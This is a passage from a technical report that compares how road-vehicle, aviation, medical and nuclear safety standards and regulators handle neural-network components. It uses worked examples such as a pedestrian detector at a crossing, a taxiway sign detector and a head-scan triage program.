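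PAS 1881 has a better record of use than BS 30440. BSI has published three editions in six years, and even the first drew on a framework that several vehicle trials had already used. BSI's *How BS 30440 is powering safer smarter NHS innovation* gives two examples of BS 30440 in use. NHS South East London worked with London's other regional health bodies to build a process for introducing AI, based on the standard. Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust used the standard to compare two tools that detect fractures, first on old X-rays and then alongside normal work without influencing it.

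The better tool had an accuracy of 97%, found 93% of fractures and correctly cleared 98.8% of the cases without one. These figures imply that about 31% of the cases had a fracture. In 1,000 such cases, the tool would miss about 22 fractures and raise about eight false alarms. Whether 22 missed fractures is acceptable depends on whether a radiologist also looks at the images and how soon. The example comes from the organisation that sells BS 30440. It shows that a hospital can use the standard to organise a careful comparison, but it does not involve an independent auditor certifying a product.

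A5 had no record of use as a draft in July 2026, although auditors have experience with the C5 method behind it.

The supply of assessors is growing faster than the methods they can use. The British BSI has carried out specialist reviews of AI in medical devices since 2023, and in 2025 it was seeking designation to assess products under the EU's AI Act. In Germany, the magazine manage it reported in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* on 27 November 2026 that the TÜV companies were making AI certification a routine service. At about the same time, TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a paper on the most advanced AI models, called for more testing expertise and a binding international safety framework. Routine certification will give assessors practice, but certifying the truck's network would still require a limit on how many people it may miss and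 an accepted way to test whether it meets that limit. Neither BSI nor the German Federal Office has published these.

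## What do the road-vehicle documents require?

Car makers also lack an agreed limit on how many people a network may miss, but ISO gives them more detailed guidance on how to set and justify one. This guidance is spread across four documents. The examples in the table all involve a car that must stop for a pedestrian crossing the road.

| Document | Type | What it covers | Example at the crossing |
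|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | International Standard | Faults in electronics and software | A broken wire stops the command from reaching the brakes |
| ISO 21448:2022 | International Standard | Harm from a system that has no fault but does not perform well enough, or that people foreseeably misuse | Low sun hides the pedestrian from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Publicly available specification | AI elements in vehicles | The network misses the pedestrian because its training pictures showed nobody with an umbrella |
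| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Technical specification | Automated driving as a whole | The car needs a safe response when it sees badly and nobody is ready to take over |

### Faults and poor performance

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first car that lets the driver look away from the road. It explains that ISO 26262 takes the specification of the vehicle function as given. If the specification does not require the car to slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction.

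The standard grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the situation arises) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm. Adding the three ratings reproduces the table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Failing to stop for a pedestrian might score 3 + 4 + 3 in a car without a driver, which is ASIL D. If an attentive driver can brake, the controllability rating falls to 1 and the result is ASIL B.

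A learned component rated QM can still cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. They rated the hazard QM despite scoring it 2 for severity and 2 for controllability, which the ASIL table allows only if the situation is rare. ISO 21448 still requires developers to assess the remaining risk, because somebody could be hurt and might not be able to prevent it.

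ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even though nothing has broken. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, cites the standard's example of a detector that ignores a skateboarder because the skateboarder is moving faster than the pedestrians in the training data.

### What PAS 8800 adds

PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it. ISO 26262 still covers the rest of the vehicle and any conventional component inside the AI system, such as a hand-written filter that cleans up the camera image.

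One example is a network that estimates how full a car's battery is. The network uses no camera or radar, so it needed to follow only ISO 26262 and PAS 8800. A simple monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks estimates that could lead to a fire. The monitor can take over safety requirements only for failures it can catch, so the network must still meet the rest.

ISO/TS 5083 brings the other documents together for automated driving. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as mainly for Level 3, where a person must take over when prompted, and Level 4, where the car must reach a safe state by itself. One of its annexes applies PAS 8800 to these cars.

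ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) states in its introduction that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Most clauses instead contain general requirements and list the documents that developers have to produce. The aim is an assurance argument written for each project. PAS 8800 adapts much of TR 5469 to road vehicles but does not use its classes. Hazard analysis is out of scope, so developers must use the results of analyses done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

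### From the vehicle to the network

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through this kind of derivation four years before PAS 8800 appeared. Their starting requirement is that a self-driving car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. It would apply equally to a car without AI. The operational design domain is UK roads in daylight and varying weather. From this they derived three requirements for the detector:

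- at 50 metres from the crossing, it identifies every pedestrian who is on the crossing or within a metre of it
- it misses a pedestrian in no more than one in five video frames
- it places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The 50 metres is supposed to be the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it loses 20 km/h every second. But such a car stops in three seconds and covers only 25 metres, because its speed falls steadily. The extra 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and react, but they also make the network's task harder, because a person 50 metres away appears half as tall in the image as one 25 metres away.

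The second requirement is ambiguous. If the limit applies to every run of five frames, the network can never miss the pedestrian in two consecutive frames. If it applies to a whole second of video, which is 30 frames, the network may miss the pedestrian in six consecutive frames, during which the car travels more than three metres. Gauerhof and colleagues chose the limit because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame, and did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions.

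In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start from a failure rate for a system that keeps a car in its lane. The probability that the car leaves its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. They allocate 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of this to perception, which fails if its estimate of the car's position in the lane is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. From there, they derive requirements that a machine-learning developer can test, including finding more than 91% of lane markings.

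The last step depends on judgement. The paper's model of how errors persist from frame to frame gives a minimum accuracy of 97.3%, but its final requirement is 88.9%, chosen after considering other protections in the car and test results. This allows about four times as many errors. The other protections may justify the difference, but an assessor would need to see how much each one contributes, which the paper does not include.

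PAS 8800 also covers cases where the network cannot meet a requirement. Skoglund and colleagues describe a loop in which the AI team reports the problem and the vehicle team changes the design, for example by adding another type of sensor or restricting the operating conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that PAS 8800 covers AI that meets its requirements for only some of the possible inputs. If the pedestrian detector is not good enough at 50 metres, the vehicle team could limit the car to 40 km/h as it approaches crossings. The same braking would then stop it in 11 metres instead of 25.

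### From root cause to hazard

PAS 8800 describes safety-related properties that developers can use to support a safety claim. They are a subset of the general AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, which include robustness, reliability and predictability. A robust pedestrian detector, for example, still works with rain on the lens. As with the properties in TR 5469, developers have to choose a measure and a limit for each one.

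The document also sets out a causal chain from root cause to error to hazard. Suppose the root cause is that the training pictures contain nobody under an open umbrella. The error is that the network then outputs "no pedestrian" for a woman with an umbrella, and the hazard is that the car does not brake.

According to slides from Jama Software (2025), PAS 8800 traces such systematic errors to problems with the data or the design. In a design-related version of the example, engineers shrink the images to save computing time, and the woman becomes too small to recognise. The two errors look the same in a test report, but more pictures of umbrellas would fix only the one caused by the data. Developers who find an error therefore have to assess its risk and look for its cause before deciding whether to change the requirements, the data, the model or the development process. PAS 8800 also covers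 random hardware errors, such as a memory fault that changes one of the network's weights.

### The data life cycle

Data have their own life cycle, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes in six phases. The second column applies these phases to the crossing.

| Phase | Work on the pedestrian data |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Decide which ages, poses, distances and weather the pictures must include |
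| Design | Decide which pictures to take on real roads and which to simulate |
| Implementation | Collect the pictures and label the people in them |
| Verification | Check the data against the written requirements |
| Validation | Check that the data serve their purpose in realistic scenarios |
| Maintenance | Add pictures when streets change, for example when electric scooters become common |

PAS 8800 recommends a safety analysis in each of the first three phases. One method uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to help engineers find gaps. For the crossing, the gaps might be no wheelchair users, fewer children than on real streets, and wrong labels on people half hidden by a parked van.

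The document also lists nine properties of a good dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence is easy to violate by accident. If developers put every second frame of a video into the training set and the rest into the test set, the test set will contain nearly the same images of people as the training set. The two sets can also overlap in location. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues cite a study of two public datasets for mapping roads, in which performance dropped significantly once the training and test data came from different locations.

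It is harder to specify when the data are good enough. Gauerhof and colleagues require only a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, distances and weather. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues give numerical examples, such as at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data. That is easy to check, but it is only about 73 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. Another example requires at least 10,000 fully labelled images for training and validation, which 10,000 images of an empty road would satisfy. Such requirements are useful only alongside requirements for what the images must show.

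### The assurance argument

Clause 8 of PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument, which combines the evidence from the other steps. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that PAS 8800 treats this argument as work that continues throughout the system's life, not as a report written before release. An annex gives an example structure. Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) had proposed a similar approach, which combines a causal model with four categories of evidence.

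For the crossing example, the top claim might be that the detector does not create an unreasonable risk at UK crossings in daylight. Developers would support it by showing how they derived the 50-metre requirement, analysed the data, tested the detector and planned for the period after release. They would also have to defend their assumptions. ISO's August 2024 draft of the annex includes "assurance claim points", where developers add reasons to trust an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning.

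This could expose a serious weakness in the example. Gauerhof and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that pedestrians cross the road only at crossings. A manufacturer could not defend that assumption for British streets, however good its test results were.

The structure does not determine whether the argument is convincing. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. It similarly reports that ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, give high-level guidance, and that developers have to work out the details for each case.

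### Monitoring after release

Clause 14 requires developers to plan for the time after release. They collect data from cars on the road, evaluate new risks, take countermeasures and periodically re-examine the assurance argument. A retrained model needs new validation and approval before it goes into the cars.

Because a missed pedestrian often leaves no record, developers need indirect signs of misses, such as a runtime monitor's warnings or a driver braking hard when the software detected nothing. People can later label a sample of the recordings to measure the actual miss rate. If the detector turns out to miss riders on e-scooters, the manufacturer could lower the car's speed near crossings while it collects new images and retrains the network.

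### Who sets the numbers?

PAS 8800 does not state how many pedestrians a car may miss. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They say those standards do not show how to do this for Level 3 automation and above. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a numerical limit but is vague about the method. ISO 26262 calls for developers to correct every error they find, which is impossible for a pedestrian detector because it will always miss somebody eventually.

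ISO 21448 offers principles for choosing the overall limit. One is a positive risk balance, meaning that the system must prevent more harm than it causes. People can still disagree about, for example, whether to compare the car with an average driver or a careful one.

BMW's approach was to measure each part of the system and combine the results. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

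p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, so the method reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. As with the truck's camera and laser scanner, the calculation holds only if the sensors rarely miss the same person for the same reason, such as thick fog.

Even a precise target can leave out the most important error. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* limits the share of wrong detections among those that the car accepts, which reduces braking for objects that do not exist. But a detector could meet the limit by rejecting almost everything, including real pedestrians, so developers would need a separate limit on missed objects.

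Dividing a limit into shares also requires parts to assign them to. Some newer cars use a single network that turns camera images directly into a planned path, and it may have no separate pedestrian detector to test. Chen and colleagues, including an engineer at Wayve, which develops such systems, say that the systems' safety is difficult to justify by standards alone because no validated standards exist for them.

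### The planned successors

ISO has started to turn PAS 8800 into a series. On 10 February 2026 it registered proposals for two more publicly available specifications, PAS 8800-1 on definitions and concepts and PAS 8800-2 on general requirements (ISO, 2026). In early March both were still at stage 10.00, the registration of a proposal, and neither had a target date. It is unclear from the titles whether Part 2 will contain numerical limits. The current edition has to become another type of document or lapse by December 2030.

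China announced a more ambitious project on 8 September 2026. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI, says that Chinese and American experts will jointly lead work on an international standard for AI safety in cars, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. According to the report, current international standards contain only general principles and lack detailed rules for autonomous driving. This criticism is largely fair, since the introduction to PAS 8800 acknowledges this.

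Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said the project mainly aimed to set numerical indicators and measures for controlling risk. He gave a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for autonomous driving, which developers would divide among AI subsystems and driving situations, so the figure seems to apply to the whole driving function rather than to a single network. Li described it as a well-known measure. It may therefore be a starting point for the standard, and the drafters may not have agreed on it as a limit.

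The report does not define an incident. Its limit of one per 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, is ten times the upper limit for SIL 1 and 10,000 times the limit that Shahbeigi and colleagues set for leaving the lane. If every incident were a failure that could kill somebody, this limit would be very weak. It would be more plausible if most incidents were minor, such as an unnecessary stop. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drove two hours a day could have 20 incidents a day and still meet the limit.

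Dividing the figure would at least produce a numerical limit for each function, which PAS 8800 lacks. Suppose pedestrian detection were given a tenth of the total, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a car met pedestrians at ten crossings an hour. The car could then fail to stop at one in a million of those crossings. By the 3/λ calculation, supporting the limit for the whole car would take about 30,000 hours without an incident, which 100 cars could complete in under two weeks of continuous driving. Supporting the limit for pedestrian detection alone would take ten times as long.

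The Standardization Administration of China has approved the start of the project. CRI does not mention an international committee, document number or international vote, so it is unclear whether the project is separate from the PAS 8800 series or will become part of it.

### UL 4600: prescribing the safety case

The American standard UL 4600 prescribes what the safety case must address but leaves the choice of technology and development process to the manufacturer. The standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Like PAS 1881, it lists topics, but in much more detail and for vehicles without a safety driver. Some items are mandatory, while developers may leave out others if they give a good reason. The standard also requires an independent assessment and indicators that show after release whether the claims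 in the safety case still hold.

For the crossing, UL 4600 would require the manufacturer to explain how the car deals with different kinds of pedestrians, including people who behave unexpectedly. The assessor could reject a safety case that left out people who step into the road away from the crossing. The main argument for this approach is that developers are bad at noticing what they have forgotten, and a long list drawn from other people's experience helps. The approach also works for a car with a single large network, because it does not require a separate pedestrian detector.

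A list can also encourage box-ticking, and it is less helpful to the engineers who build the detector. PAS 8800 gives them a sequence of work, from requirements and data to testing and monitoring, that fits the ISO 26262 process their company already uses. This is particularly useful to a supplier that delivers only the detector and cannot write a safety case for the whole car. But PAS 8800 depends on a good hazard analysis from somebody else. If that analysis overlooks people who cross elsewhere, the supplier may follow the process carefully and still build a detector for the wrong task.

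A manufacturer can use PAS 8800 to develop the network and UL 4600 to check the safety case of the whole car. It would still have to choose its own limit for missed pedestrians, because neither document sets one.

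## What do aviation, medicine and nuclear power rely on?

Aviation, medicine and nuclear power rely on strong regulators. None of these fields has a finished standard for showing that a neural network is safe, but their regulators can approve a product without one if they accept the evidence for it. Medical regulators have done this many times. Aviation regulators are still writing their rules, and nuclear regulators have so far mostly published principles and studies.

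### Why DO-178C does not work for a neural network

European and American rules require that any failure that could destroy a large aircraft be extremely improbable, which manufacturers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The rules do not prescribe how to write the software. Manufacturers normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. Aviation authorities accept it as a way of complying with the law, although it is not law itself.

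DO-178C grades software by the worst effect of a failure. Among other things, the grade determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must execute |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every decision, with evidence that each condition in it can change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
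| D | Minor | No coverage target |
| E | No effect on safety | No requirements |

As in IEC 61508-3, the process depends on tracing in both directions between requirements, code and tests. Developers refine the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

The system described earlier warns pilots about No Entry signs on taxiways. One requirement might be that its alarm sounds within half a second of a confirmed sign, and a few lines of code would trace to that. Another might be that the network detects signs from 50 metres away. Developers could list the trained weights as low-level requirements, and the code would trace fully to them. But reviewers also have to confirm that these low-level requirements fulfil the high-level requirement to detect signs from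 that distance, and nobody can explain why a particular weight has to be 0.217 for the network to do so.

Backward tracing, which finds conventional code that no requirement explains, does not help with a neural network either. Most weights affect many different outputs, so reviewers cannot identify the ones that make the network mistake the red tail of a parked aircraft for a sign.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) notes that developers may be unable to fully describe a learned system's behaviour by breaking down its requirements. Its alternative combines a classification of how much authority the AI has with a development process called learning assurance.

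### EASA's levels of AI

The levels run from 0 to 3 and depend on the role left to people. A trade article, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, also lists the sublevels. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts sensor recordings for storage |
| 1A | Assists a person | Marks nearby aircraft on a display |
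| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends an airport for a diversion |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person on tasks divided in advance | Handles routine radio frequency changes while the pilot supervises |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person on a shared problem | Replans a route together with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Flies a cargo drone that a remote operator can redirect |
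| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Flies the same drone with no operator |

The warehouse truck, whose network brakes without asking anybody, would be at Level 3.

A system's level describes its authority, not how dangerous its failure would be. A Level 1 display that fails to show an approaching aircraft could contribute to a collision, while a Level 3 system that dims the cabin lights could hardly hurt anyone. EASA told Halldale that its assurance requirements therefore also depend on a system's effect on safety, as they do for conventional systems.

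Engineers may also use AI as a tool when they develop or maintain an aircraft. EASA would let them use it without formally qualifying it if they fully and independently verify its output. For example, an AI tool might write test cases for the alarm software. If engineers check every test against the requirements, they should catch any bad ones. If they rely on the tool to decide that the tests are complete, they would have to show that the tool is good enough for the risk.

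### The steps of learning assurance

EASA proposed learning assurance because correct code is little evidence of what a network has learned. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback initial regulatory guidance machine learning algorithms aircraft systems* (2021) quotes EASA's argument that assurance should shift to the data, the learning and the verification of both. EASA wants to open the "AI black box" only as far as practicable, so it does not expect anyone to explain every weight.

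The traditional development process has the shape of a V. Developers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests. Learning assurance has the shape of a W, because developers verify the model twice, once after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. For the sign detector, the steps would be:

| Step | Work on the sign detector |
|---|---|
| Requirements management | Define the airports, weather and distances it must handle, and how often it may miss a sign |
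| Data management | Collect and label pictures, and keep training and test data apart |
| Learning process management | Choose the type of network, the training method and the criteria for success |
| Model training | Train the network |
| Learning process verification | Test the trained network on pictures it has not seen |
| Model implementation | Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer |
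| Inference model verification | Test the converted network on that computer |
| Independent data and learning verification | Have other people check that the data and the learning met their requirements |

The second round of tests matters because converting the network can change its results. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits so that the network runs faster. If the original network gives a sign a score of 0.503 and the threshold for detection is 0.5, rounding the weights could lower the score enough that the converted network misses the sign.

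EASA sees the main difficulty in guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample also performs adequately on new data. A standard bound shows what such a guarantee can look like. If testers measure the miss rate on n independent pictures, then with probability 1 − δ the true rate differs from the measured one by at most:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, ε is about 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds only if the test pictures match the conditions the aircraft will meet. EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, therefore studied how complete and representative data are, as well as generalisation and robustness.

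An uncertainty of 1.4 percentage points is also very large compared with a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. Learning assurance can support the use of a warning system that pilots do not depend on, but it gives no comparable evidence for a network whose failure alone could destroy the aircraft.

### What is binding in aviation?

EASA's concept papers are guidance, and its new rules are still proposals. The second concept paper, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, as part of its response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the consultation lasted three months. The proposal also covers Levels 1 and 2, and it includes both supervised learning, where people label the data, and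 unsupervised learning, where they do not.

This proposal sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI. A second proposal should connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work includes the first proposal but not the second.

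EASA (2026) also released a draft of its third concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules) and Level 3 AI. It also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

Guidance can still become binding for a single aircraft. When a design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover, EASA can set a special condition, which the manufacturer must meet to get the certificate. According to its AI roadmap of May 2023, EASA was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. The method is flexible, but the next manufacturer cannot be sure that EASA will set the same condition.

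EASA told Halldale that the proposed rules would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function may be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain these systems offline and introduce each update through a controlled change process. The sign detector would be a natural candidate under these limits, because losing its warning counts as a minor failure.

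The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It also wants authorities to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. That could mean the same level of safety, which EASA supports, or the same traceability, which would exclude nearly every neural network, including one that only gave pilots an extra warning.

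Approvals are coming slowly. Dubois (2024) reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA had a framework for certifying a first Level 1 system in 2025. In September 2026, EASA still described AI assistance for aircrew as something industry was exploring and named no certified system. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. EASA's 2026 paper gives no such dates.

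### The unfinished standard ED-324/ARP6983

Manufacturers also need an agreed engineering process for satisfying EASA. Two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are jointly writing a standard for this. The standard, ED-324/ARP6983, will cover the development and certification of aeronautical products that use AI.

EUROCAE invited public comments on the draft of ED-324 from 1 August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. In October 2026, Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* described it as a draft that defines a development life cycle for the machine-learning parts of a system.

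Even after publication, the standard will become an accepted route to certification only when authorities recognise it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did for DO-178C in an advisory circular. Until then, the maker of the sign detector could use the draft to organise its work but would still have to agree with EASA on what evidence is enough.

### How medicine applies ISO 14971 to machine learning

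Medical-device manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971 to meet legal requirements on risk. The European edition is a harmonised standard, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also recognises ISO 14971.

On 17 June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification that gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. An earlier British and American guide, BS/AAMI 34971, covers the same subject. Manufacturers still carry out the risk management that ISO 14971 requires.

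Under that standard, a manufacturer defines the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then reduces the risks by changing the design if possible, adding protective measures if not, and warning users only as a last resort. If a risk remains too high, the medical benefit must outweigh it. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps collecting information and revises the analysis.

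A common way to estimate the probability of harm is to split it in two:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose a program searches head scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. A hospital makes 10,000 head scans a year, of which 400 show a bleed. The program misses 5% of these, so 20 patients with a bleed wait in the ordinary queue, and P₁ is 0.002 per scan. If the wait harms 3% of them, P₂ is 0.03, and the probability of harm is P₁ × P₂ = 0.00006 per scan, or 0.6 patients harmed a year.

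The benefit can be much larger. If all 400 patients previously waited and the wait harmed 2% of them, it harmed eight patients a year. But the program may also lead radiologists to look less carefully at scans it has not moved forward. If they overlook two more bleeds a year as a result, and both patients are harmed, the total rises from 0.6 to 2.6. An accuracy test of the program alone would not reveal those two cases, because they depend on how radiologists react to it.

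ISO 14971 does not set a maximum acceptable risk. Manufacturers set their own criteria, which regulators or other assessors review, so two manufacturers can reach different decisions about the same error. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of some harm, it must still list the possible consequences and consider them. This is useful for machine learning, where the probability of an unfamiliar error may be unknown.

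### What regulators already accept in medicine

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices has more than 1,000 entries, most of them for radiology. Some make decisions that a specialist would otherwise make. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks pictures of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician interpreting them.

The main evidence was a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. According to the FDA, the program correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. It missed about one affected patient in eight. No aviation authority would accept such a rate for a function an aircraft depends on. In medicine it can be acceptable because the disease usually develops slowly, patients with a negative result are told to be retested in a year, and many people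 with diabetes otherwise have no eye examination.

### Approving changes to a model in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a medical program may need a new authorisation for each significant change. This delays improvements as well as mistakes. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA the power to approve planned changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance recommends three parts, which might look like this for the program that finds bleeds:

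| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the program to work with two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | Test each version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Release it only if it finds at least 95% of bleeds on every make of scanner |
| Impact assessment | Explain why the change is worth the risk that performance falls on the original scanners, and how the tests would reveal this |

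A manufacturer that follows the approved plan can release the new version without another application. If a version fails the test, the manufacturer keeps the old one in use. A version that also looked for blood clots would have a different intended use, so it would need a new application.

An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not, because a manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally. A plan can include automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals. This is more permissive than EASA's proposal, but the manufacturer still has to define the changes and the tests in advance.

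A weak protocol could let bad versions through. Suppose a version that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the manufacturer trains 14 such versions and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure. Reusing the same test scans causes a related problem, because developers gradually learn which changes improve the score on those scans.

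### What British nuclear regulation requires

Operators of British nuclear sites need a licence and must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether they have done so. These duties are binding, but they do not require or forbid any particular technology. In April 2024, ONR reported that nobody had yet used AI to perform critical safety or security functions in the civil nuclear sector.

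The most detailed study of how that could change is Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy completed for ONR in March. It is advice to the regulator and contains no rules. Adelard explains that the sector justifies computer-based safety systems in two ways. Operators show production excellence, meaning that developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning. They also provide independent confidence-building measures, in which other people thoroughly examine and test the finished system.

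A learned component weakens the assurance provided by both good development practice and independent testing. Good practice for training networks is still changing, and following it does not prevent faults the way reviewing conventional code does. Independent testers also lose one of their best methods, which is to test at the boundaries where a system's behaviour should change. If a conventional alarm should sound at 300°C, they can test it at 299, 300 and 301°C and reasonably infer what it does at 250°C. A network that detects cracks in pipes has no obvious boundaries to test, and it may fail on an ordinary picture unlike any of the difficult cases.

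### Analysing the whole system first

Adelard concludes that building enough confidence in the AI component itself is very unlikely to be feasible. Operators should therefore begin with the whole system, including the people, sensors, training data and conventional equipment. Adelard calls this whole an "AI-modulated system", because the usual term "AI-enabled" implies a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

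An operator can then justify the system by showing that the plant tolerates any failure of the AI, that something else prevents the failure from causing harm, or that the AI reduces other risks by more than it adds. Most real systems would combine these arguments.

For example, a network might adjust the flow of cooling water to save energy, while a conventional limiter keeps the flow between 90% and 110% of its normal value. If engineers show that every value in this range is safe, the network cannot overheat the plant by choosing a bad value. The limiter may also need to control how fast the flow changes. Adelard warns that networks can react to small amounts of noise with oscillating outputs, and a valve that constantly moves back and forth will wear out even if each position is safe.

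Safe limits alone do not justify using the AI. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limiter would be just as safe. The operator still has to show that the AI does something useful that a simpler controller could not.

For most of the study, Adelard assumes that training ends before the system enters service. If the system kept learning, the operator would have to show that every possible future change was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The exception is an application where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might learn to do. Even a fixed model may need to be completely revalidated after retraining, since changing only the order of the training data can change how it behaves.

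People can provide some of the protection, but only if they can recognise a mistake and have time to correct it. Adelard wants operators of AI systems to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves. But one reason companies buy AI is to have less skilled, cheaper staff do the work, and a company that plans to do this cannot also count on those staff to catch the AI's mistakes.

### When is a runtime monitor feasible?

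Adelard describes three regions for a monitor: one where the system is safe, one where it works effectively, and its normal operating envelope, which should lie inside both. A monitor is feasible if engineers can define the boundaries of these regions in measurable quantities, and if it detects a problem early enough for the system to reach a safe state. The limits must also leave enough room for the AI to be useful.

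Suppose an AI system controls a waste-treatment process that becomes dangerous at 350°C. After a fault, the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, and an operator needs ten minutes to understand the alarm and shut the process down, so the monitor must raise the alarm at 330°C. If the process normally runs at 340°C, the alarm will sound all the time. An automatic shutdown that takes one minute could start at 348°C, which would make the process feasible to monitor at its normal temperature.

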